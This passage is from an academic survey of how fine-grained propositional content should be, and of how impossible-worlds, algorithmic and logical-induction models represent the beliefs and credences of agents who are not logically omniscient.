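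David Chalmers also takes into account the *primary intensions* of words, which capture roughly what a word would pick out depending on how the world turned out to be. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" might have turned out to name different bodies, so the two sentences about Venus now differ in content. But "3 < 9" and "9 > 3" still differ in content as well, and in other cases Chalmers's contents are too coarse. Let "ν" name the smallest positive number x for which cos(x/2) = 0, which is π. Then "ν = π" has the same structure and the same intensions as "π = π", but only the first is informative. Chalmers has suggested that "ν" might have a complex content despite being a simple symbol. Bjerring and Schwarz answer that he then needs a new account of structure, since his official theory ties structure to grammar.

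Both theories are consistent because they deny that neighbouring sentences have the same content. But they therefore conflict with most of the judgements that made an intermediate grain attractive.

### Two ways out

One of the two options Bjerring and Schwarz leave is to stop assigning contents to sentences and instead study relations between sentences, such as equipollence or *same-saying* (saying the same thing). These relations need not be transitive and can vary with context.

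The other option is to keep contents, accept that they are too coarse or too fine, and explain away the judgements that don't fit. Stalnaker does this in his account of assertion. He holds that the content of "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is the set of all possible worlds, so taken at face value the sentence rules out no possible world. A hearer who assumes that the speaker has a point will therefore conclude that the speaker wants to convey something else, namely that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" pick out the same heavenly body. This is false at some possible worlds, so she can learn something from it. Nathan Salmon similarly appeals to conversation to explain why we resist swapping the two names in belief reports.

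Bjerring and Schwarz doubt that facts about conversation can explain all the judgements that seem to require an intermediate grain. They prefer to give up the assumption that "Alice believes that A" simply states a relation between Alice and the content of A. Without that assumption, someone who believes that 2+2=4 need not believe that there are infinitely many primes, even if the two sentences have the same content. But this leaves open what a belief report states, and any answer will have to explain why "nearly" and "almost" are interchangeable in such reports while sentences stating different mathematical truths are not.

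### Bjerring and Skipper's Fregean semantics

Bjerring himself, with Mattias Skipper, later developed a theory that seems to get both neighbours and ends right. It represents a reasoner's ability by a set S of inference rules that require no observation, and by the number n of steps she can take immediately. The definitions are as follows:

- A *scenario* is a set of sentences from which the rules in S do not yield a contradiction within n steps. It may be incomplete.
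- A sentence A is true at a scenario if the rules yield A from it within n steps, and false if they yield ¬A.
- The content of A, its *epistemic n-intension*, is the function that assigns to each scenario the truth value of A there, if it has one.
- A and B have *indistinguishable* contents if "A if and only if B" is true at every scenario.

Bjerring and Skipper prove that a sentence is true at every scenario exactly when one can derive it from no premises within n steps of the rules. One scenario is the empty set, so a sentence true at every scenario must be derivable from no premises. Conversely, a sentence derivable from no premises is still derivable when premises are added. So A and B are indistinguishable exactly when one can derive "A if and only if B" from no premises within n steps.

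For example, let n be 2 and count one step for inferring a conjunction or one of its parts. A is then indistinguishable from "A and A", because getting from one to the other and back takes two steps. In the same way, "A and A" is indistinguishable from "(A and A) and (A and A)". But getting from A to the longest sentence and back takes four steps, so these two are distinguishable. Indistinguishability is therefore intransitive, which the chain seems to require. If n is 0, any two sentences are distinguishable. As n grows without limit, all sentences whose equivalence is provable from S become indistinguishable.

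This does not refute the 2017 result, and Bjerring and Skipper do not claim it does. They accept that neighbours agree and that the ends differ, but they deny that the sameness in these judgements is identity.

But their theory also assigns each sentence a content, and identity between these contents is still transitive. Suppose a scenario contains only ¬¬(A and B), with n still at 2. One step yields "A and B" and a second yields A, so A is true there. "A and A" would take a third step, so it is neither true nor false there. A and "A and A" therefore have different contents, even though the theory counts them as indistinguishable. The contents themselves are too fine, as Bjerring and Schwarz would predict. The theory gets its good verdicts from provability within n steps, a relation between sentences that one can define without mentioning scenarios or contents, so Bjerring and Skipper have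 in effect taken the first of the two ways out.

The good verdicts also depend on the choice of n and S. To make "there are infinitely many primes" indistinguishable from "the number of primes is infinite", Bjerring and Skipper add a rule that leads from one wording to the other. They regard the freedom to choose n and S as an advantage, since the right grain varies with context. But a theory with enough freedom can fit almost any set of judgements, including mistaken ones.

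### Overfitting

Timothy Williamson makes this complaint about fine-grained theories in general. A scientist *overfits* when she adds adjustable parameters to an equation until its curve passes through nearly every data point, errors included. *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (Williamson 2025) devotes a chapter to hyperintensional theories as a case study. Williamson thinks their supporters rely on apparent counterexamples produced by *heuristics*, quick ways of answering a question that usually work but sometimes fail. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the book's first chapter, he calls misleading counterexamples "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold.

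In *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*, Berto discusses Williamson's example that people tend to accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" but reject the reverse. "Vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so the two halves of each sentence have the same content and the preference must come from something else. Williamson suggests that we like explanations to lead from familiar words to less familiar ones.

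The other example is Saul Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, who sincerely says in French that London is pretty and in English that it is not, unaware that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. We normally infer what people believe from what they sincerely say, and assume that a true belief report stays true when translated. Together, these principles yield contradictory descriptions of Pierre. Williamson concludes that our ways of ascribing beliefs are fallible, so theories that try to fit all the resulting judgements are trying to fit some mistaken ones.

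The chain argument gives Williamson some support, because it shows that our judgements about sameness of content cannot all be right if sameness of content is identity. But it doesn't show which judgements are wrong. In the arithmetical chain, Williamson can deny that the first and last lines differ in content, since all twelve lines are true at the same possible worlds. In Hornischer's chain of synonyms, the first and last sentences are true at different worlds, so he has to deny instead that every sentence has the same content as the next. Even sets of possible worlds are therefore too fine-grained for some everyday judgements.

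Berto replies that one can also *underfit*, by keeping a simple theory despite good data. He claims only that *some* sentences differ in content although they are true at the same possible worlds, so Williamson has to explain away every apparent example. "2+2=4" and "3+3=6" are equally simple and familiar, yet they seem to differ in content. Berto thinks this is because they have different topics. On his theory, a content consists of a set of possible worlds and a topic, and two sentences have the same content when both match. Words like "and" and "not" add nothing to the topic.

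Since these contents are objects, Berto has to deny either that neighbouring sentences in a chain always have the same content or that the sentences at its ends have different contents. Which he denies depends on the chain. "It is raining" is trivially equivalent to "it is raining, or it is raining and Bob is in Rome", but Berto gives them different contents because the longer sentence introduces Bob as a topic. But if a chain only rearranges the same simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not", the topic never changes, so the ends have the same content even if an expert needs an hour to see that they are equivalent. Topics therefore explain why we distinguish some equivalent sentences, but not why a long proof can be informative.

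Topics may also fail to separate some simple sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a related theory by Stephen Yablo. If your neighbour Mike is Jack the Ripper, then "Mike is Mike" and "Mike is Jack the Ripper" are about the same man and are true for the same reason. Yablo's theory gives them the same content, even though only the second would give you important new information.

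Jago earlier defended a world for every set of sentences, but later argued in *A Granular Synthesis*, which discusses Williamson's book, that a medium grain, between sets of possible worlds and sets that include impossible ones, is worth taking seriously. *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) explores an approach with roughly this grain, on which the content of a sentence depends on the particular states that would make it true, its *truthmakers*. In a simple version, the state of its raining makes "it is raining" true. The longer sentence about Bob has a second truthmaker, which combines the rain with Bob's being in Rome, so the two sentences differ in content.

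In this version, swapping the two sides of "and" leaves the truthmakers unchanged, and so does replacing "not (A and B)" with "not-A or not-B". A medium-grained account of this kind divides chains much as Berto's does. Neighbouring sentences differ in content when a step introduces new truthmakers, and the first and last sentences have the same content when no step does. The sentence with hundreds of clauses would keep its content through every swap, so a reader's failure to recognise it needs some explanation other than a change in content, as it does on Williamson's theory.

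## Do the problems carry over to credences and to limited reasoners?

In the possible-worlds model, an agent is certain of every logical truth and never more confident of a sentence than of its consequences. In *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, Elliott (2017) uses a simple construction to show that adding impossible worlds removes both requirements.

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.7 in "p and q", 0.5 in p, 0.2 in an unrelated sentence r, and 0 in every other sentence. No distribution of probability over possible worlds gives these numbers, because p is true at every possible world where "p and q" is true. But if any set of sentences counts as a world, four worlds are enough:

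| Sentences in the world | Probability |
|---|---|
| "p and q", p, r | 0.2 |
| "p and q", p | 0.3 |
| "p and q" | 0.2 |
| none | 0.3 |

The probabilities add up to 1. "p and q" belongs to three of the worlds and gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, p gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and r gets 0.2. The same method works for any finite list of sentences. We rank the sentences by credence, give each world the difference between two neighbouring credences, and leave the remainder for the empty world. The method requires incomplete worlds. If every world contained either r or its negation, Alice's credences in the two would have to add up to at least 1, but they add up to only 0.2.

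Halpern and Pucella use the same nesting of worlds to prove that the only law of probability that survives is that every credence lies between 0 and 1. They also compare impossible worlds with rival models of limited knowledge. One rival keeps possible worlds but adds a list of sentences the agent is *aware* of. She knows a sentence if it is on the list and true at all her live worlds. Without probabilities, this model can represent an agent who knows any given set of sentences, but only if she is allowed to have no live worlds. Adding probabilities rules out that case, because they must be assigned to at least one world. The awareness list also doesn't affect the probabilities, so equivalent sentences still get the same probability.

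Halpern and Pucella also ask where a modeller should get the impossible worlds from. Suppose Alice wonders which of k large numbers are prime. They start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers, and remove those that a simple test excludes, such as any world where 3 is not prime. Only one of the remaining worlds is possible, but Alice can't tell which. If there are two numbers and each of the four worlds has probability 1/4, her credence that the first number is prime is 1/2. If she then works out that it is prime, she excludes two worlds, and the other two each get probability 1/2.

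This is learning by exclusion, as in the possible-worlds model. It works because "and" and "not" obey their usual rules at all four worlds, which also means that Alice knows every truth of propositional logic about these sentences. Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal has a similar defect. He restricts credences to the sentences that matter for one problem and lets the agent be unsure whether one of them entails another. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, repeat Ellery Eells's objection that even a small language contains logical truths too complex for anyone to recognise.

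### Elliott's objection

Probability theory normally requires an agent who has a credence in a set of worlds to have one in its complement, the set of all other worlds. If she has credences in two sets, she must also have one in their overlap. This causes no difficulty with possible worlds, because the usual rules for "not" and "and" supply a sentence for each of these sets.

In Alice's case, the worlds that don't contain p have a total probability of 0.5. They can't represent "not p", because her credence in that is 0. No other sentence picks out exactly these worlds either, because for any two sentences, some world contains both. The worlds that contain both p and r have a total probability of 0.2, but her credence in "p and r" is 0.

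Elliott calls a set of worlds *expressible* if some sentence is true at exactly the worlds in that set. He assumes a language rich enough to express everything the agent believes to any degree, so an inexpressible set corresponds to nothing she believes to any degree. Yet the model gives her at least as many credences in inexpressible sets as in expressible ones. If the worlds where "roses are red" is not true don't represent roses not being red, it is hard to see what they represent.

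One could exclude worlds until the complements and overlaps become expressible. For every sentence A, there must then be a sentence B that is true at exactly the worlds where A is not. Elliott assumes only that for any three jointly consistent sentences, some world makes all three true and makes nothing true that directly contradicts one of them. So if A and B were consistent with each other, some world would make both true. If "not A" and "not B" were consistent with each other, some world would make neither A nor B true. Neither kind of world is possible if B is true exactly where A is not, so B must be logically equivalent to "not A".

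B could still be "not not not A". But then the agent would always see that she can add six negations to a sentence, though she might fail to see that she can add two. The only natural choice for B is "not A", and by a similar argument the only natural sentence for the overlap of A and B is "A and B".

"Not" and "and" now obey their truth tables at every world, so every valid inference that uses only these words holds at every world, however complicated it is. Worlds can still violate the truth tables for "or" and "if", provided the language does not define these words in terms of "not" and "and". Alice might accept p without accepting "p or q", but she could never accept p without accepting "not (not-p and not-q)". An agent who is infallible about inferences with "not" and "and" but unreliable about the simplest inferences with "or" and "if" is not much like an ordinary person.

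Elliott lists five possible responses:

- keep the standard model and accept that credences are coherent;
- develop a model that keeps complements and overlaps and avoids coherence without impossible worlds;
- keep impossible worlds but drop the requirement of complements and overlaps;
- reinterpret the numbers that the model gives to inexpressible sets;
- accept that people have inexpressible beliefs.

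He prefers to accept coherence, perhaps with the help of new models without impossible worlds. He thinks people may be closer to coherence than they appear, but leaves the argument for another occasion. Without that argument, a mathematician who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture remains a problem for his view, since a coherent credence in the conjecture must be 1 or 0.

Elliott also argues against the alternatives. Decision theorists often derive numerical credences from an agent's judgements about what is more likely than what, using principles about combined sets. One such principle is that adding the same worlds to two sets that lack them does not change which is more likely. Without such combinations, the judgements may yield only a ranking. Reinterpretation works for complements, since one could read the 0.5 outside the p set as the degree to which Alice rejects p, but no similar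 reading is available for overlaps. Elliott can allow a few inexpressible beliefs, perhaps about the quality of an experience, but in this model even a belief about roses brings inexpressible ones with it.

The objection is strong if every number in the model has to represent one of the agent's credences. It is weaker if only the numbers assigned to sentences are credences and the probabilities of worlds are just a formal device. But a theorist who takes this view has to explain why the device should use probabilities at all, and Elliott doubts that it adds anything to a list of sentences with a number beside each.

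### How confident can one be of a contradiction?

Bjerring's 2013 theorem creates a separate difficulty for anyone who wants complete worlds. He proved it for worlds and did not apply it to credences. The bound below is an inference from his result, and neither he nor Elliott states it.

Let K be a contradiction whose negation has a proof of n lines. Each line provides a simple check, which a world fails if it contains the negation of that line together with the premises from which the line follows in one step. If the line is a simple logical truth, containing its negation is enough to fail. A world fails one further check if it contains both K and its negation. By the reasoning behind the theorem, every complete world that contains K fails at least one of these n + 1 checks. So if Alice's credence in K is e, the probabilities of failing the checks add up to at least e, and at least one is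 e/(n + 1) or more.

With e = 0.5 and n = 99, this comes to 0.5/100 = 0.005. Alice can be undecided about a contradiction that takes 99 lines to refute while giving each check only half a per cent chance of failing. If the proof has no superfluous lines, she can do this by dividing the 0.5 equally among a hundred kinds of world, each of which fails a different check. She still has to leave some blatantly impossible worlds open, but she can give each kind very little probability. People are often in this position after a long calculation, when they trust each line but still doubt the result.

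However, the bound is much harder to accept for short proofs. With a four-line refutation, a credence of 0.5 in K requires some simple check to fail with probability at least 0.1. Conversely, if no check has more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, Alice's credence in a contradiction with a 99-line refutation is at most 0.0001, and if she is certain that no check fails, it is 0.

A student who has never doubted modus ponens can still be undecided about a theorem with a 99-line proof. She is undecided because she hasn't found the proof, not because she suspects an error in one of its lines. A model with complete worlds can give her the right credence in the theorem only by wrongly attributing to her doubts about simple logic.

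### Limits on reasoning

The bound doesn't apply to incomplete worlds, but a model that uses them still attributes either too much competence or too little. If the worlds must contain every trivial consequence of what they contain, they contain everything that follows, which Bjerring and Skipper call a collapse. Without this requirement, the model no longer captures any competence. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that credences need only respect the entailments an agent can recognise, but he set no minimum on what she must recognise. Eells pointed out that she then counts as rational as long as she is unaware of her incoherence.

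Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, therefore impose no logical laws on the worlds and treat competence as the ability to change one's beliefs by reasoning. As in their theory of content, they represent this ability with a set of inference rules and a number n of easy steps. An *n-expansion* of an impossible world contains everything in that world and may add sentences derivable from it within n steps. The agent can come to believe B within n steps if each of her live worlds has an n-expansion that contains B.

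If an agent can reach A in one step and "if A then B" in two, she can reach B in four, since modus ponens takes one more. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, need not yet believe that the streets are wet. But she is only one step from that belief, which is why she can say "yes" as soon as somebody asks her. Since she doesn't start out believing every trivial consequence of her beliefs, the model doesn't collapse into logical omniscience.

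The model also allows definite gaps in belief, which Jago's appeal to vagueness rules out. Bjerring and Skipper describe a simple artificial agent that believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. Because the agent is not omniscient, it must fail to believe some trivial consequence of its beliefs, so it definitely does not believe p₂.

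Berto and Jago object that this approach covers what agents can infer but not what they should infer. An agent who never draws an inference still fits the model, as long as she could draw some. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a person who drew every inference within reach would fill her mind with trivialities. They compare inference with gathering evidence, and doubt that a formal theory should tell people which available evidence to collect.

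Soysal's *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023) raises a different objection, that someone who can say immediately that the streets are wet surely believes it already. Soysal's example is Ola, who has never thought about the number 19,822 but can say at once that adding 2 gives 19,824. If beliefs are dispositions to act, Ola knew this all along. But she may know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing whether that number is prime, because finding out would take her too long.

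In Soysal's model, an agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". She believes the sentence exactly when the algorithm returns "yes" within a short time, usually a few seconds. Her live worlds are those that contain every sentence to which she would quickly answer "yes" and none to which she would quickly answer "no". Soysal represents competence by putting conditions on the algorithm. For example, if it returns "yes" for A within i seconds and for B within j seconds, it returns "yes" for "A and B" within i + j + k seconds, for some small k.

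This condition does not lead to a collapse, because the times for the separate beliefs are added together. Suppose the limit is five seconds and k is one. An agent who needs three seconds for A and three for B believes both, but she may need seven seconds for "A and B" and so may not believe it yet. But the algorithm now determines every belief, so one could remove the worlds without changing which beliefs the model assigns. The objection that sets of impossible worlds are redundant therefore applies here too. Soysal values the worlds because they let the objects of belief be propositions instead of sentences, and allow for beliefs that people show in action but can't put into words, but concedes that the resulting contents are extremely fine-grained. The model also covers only belief and knowledge, and would need more than a yes-or-no algorithm to represent credences.

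Skipper and Bjerring extend their own approach to credences. Reasoning replaces each of an agent's live worlds with one of its n-expansions, which takes on that world's probability. In the example of Alice's four worlds, one step from "p and q" to p adds p to the world that contained only "p and q". That world has probability 0.2, so her credence in p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, matching her credence in "p and q". Skipper and Bjerring prove more generally that if B follows from A within n steps and an agent's credence in A is x, some n-step reasoning brings her credence in B to at least x. Likewise, she can become certain of any logical truth that she can prove within n steps.

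The model doesn't follow the usual rules for combining sentences, so it is an example of the third response on Elliott's list. It also doesn't use the standard formula for conditional credence, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B. Alice's credence in "p and r" is 0, so by this formula her credence in r given p would be 0. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the probability of the worlds that contain both p and r by the probability of the worlds that contain p, which gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Bayes' theorem still holds under the new definition. But 0.2 is the probability of an overlap that no sentence expresses, so the model still relies on inexpressible sets even though it doesn't treat their probabilities as credences.

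A more serious limitation is that this kind of reasoning can raise a credence but cannot lower one, because expansions by definition only add sentences to a world. If Alice starts with a credence of 0.5 in a contradiction K and then finds a proof of its negation, her credence in the negation can rise to 1 while her credence in K stays at 0.5. To represent her lowering her credence in K, the model would need another rule that lets her exclude worlds once she finds that they are inconsistent.

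### Logical induction

If the worlds contribute so little, one might attach credences directly to sentences. McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, describes the difficulty with this in a discussion of theories on which the brain works with probabilities. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that Athens is less than 1,900 km from Berlin, and 80 per cent confident that Berlin is less than 500 km from Copenhagen. If she is coherent, she can be at most 30 per cent confident that Athens and Copenhagen are 2,500 km or more apart, since at least one of her estimates would have to be wrong. (McGregor puts the limit at 15 per cent, but the chances of error are 10 and 20 per cent and can add up.)

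Before she does the sum, she may be much less sure than this. Credences in sentences can represent her uncertainty, but they make it harder to say how she should act. Decision theory works out the consequences of an action from states of the world, which determine, for example, whether a plane with fuel for 2,500 km reaches Copenhagen. Getting from a possibly inconsistent set of sentences to a decision takes much more machinery.

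Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, do assign credences to sentences. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time. Their theory is independent of the debate about impossible worlds.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues 2017) compares credences with prices. Each sentence corresponds to a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence is 0.5 on day n, anyone may buy the share from her or sell it to her for 50 cents that day. She is a *logical inductor* if, very roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits from her over time. The condition covers only traders who take finite risks and whose strategies a computer can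 carry out in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task.

Alice could not keep her credences forever in such a market. A trader could sell her a share in "p and q" for 70 cents, buy one in p from her for 50 cents, and keep the other 20 cents. If "p and q" turns out true, the trader owes her a dollar but also receives one for p. If it turns out false, the trader owes her nothing. The trader could repeat this every day and make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor can't go on offering these prices.

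Garrabrant and colleagues show that the credences of a logical inductor become coherent in the limit. For example, if A implies B, the limiting credence in A is no higher than that in B. Logical inductors can also assign high credence to a theorem before the deductive process that supplies them with theorems has proved it.

Because logical induction assigns credences to sentences, it needs no account of when two sentences have the same content. "3 < 9" and "9 > 3" may start with different credences, but if each provably implies the other, their credences are equal in the limit. The theory never needs contents of an intermediate grain, so the argument from chains of small steps does not apply to it. On any given day, the credence can change slightly from one line of a long calculation to the next and differ greatly between the first line and the last. But logical induction does not address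 the questions that led philosophers to contents, such as what an English speaker and a French speaker have in common when both believe that it is raining.

The guarantees of logical induction also concern the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so the condition allows any set of prices on any particular day. A logical inductor could have Alice's credences today, or a credence of 0.9 in a blatant contradiction. A particular algorithm may do better, but the condition doesn't require even the simplest errors to disappear by any particular day. Skipper and Bjerring's theorems do apply at a given time, but they guarantee only that the agent could correct certain errors within n steps, not that she will.
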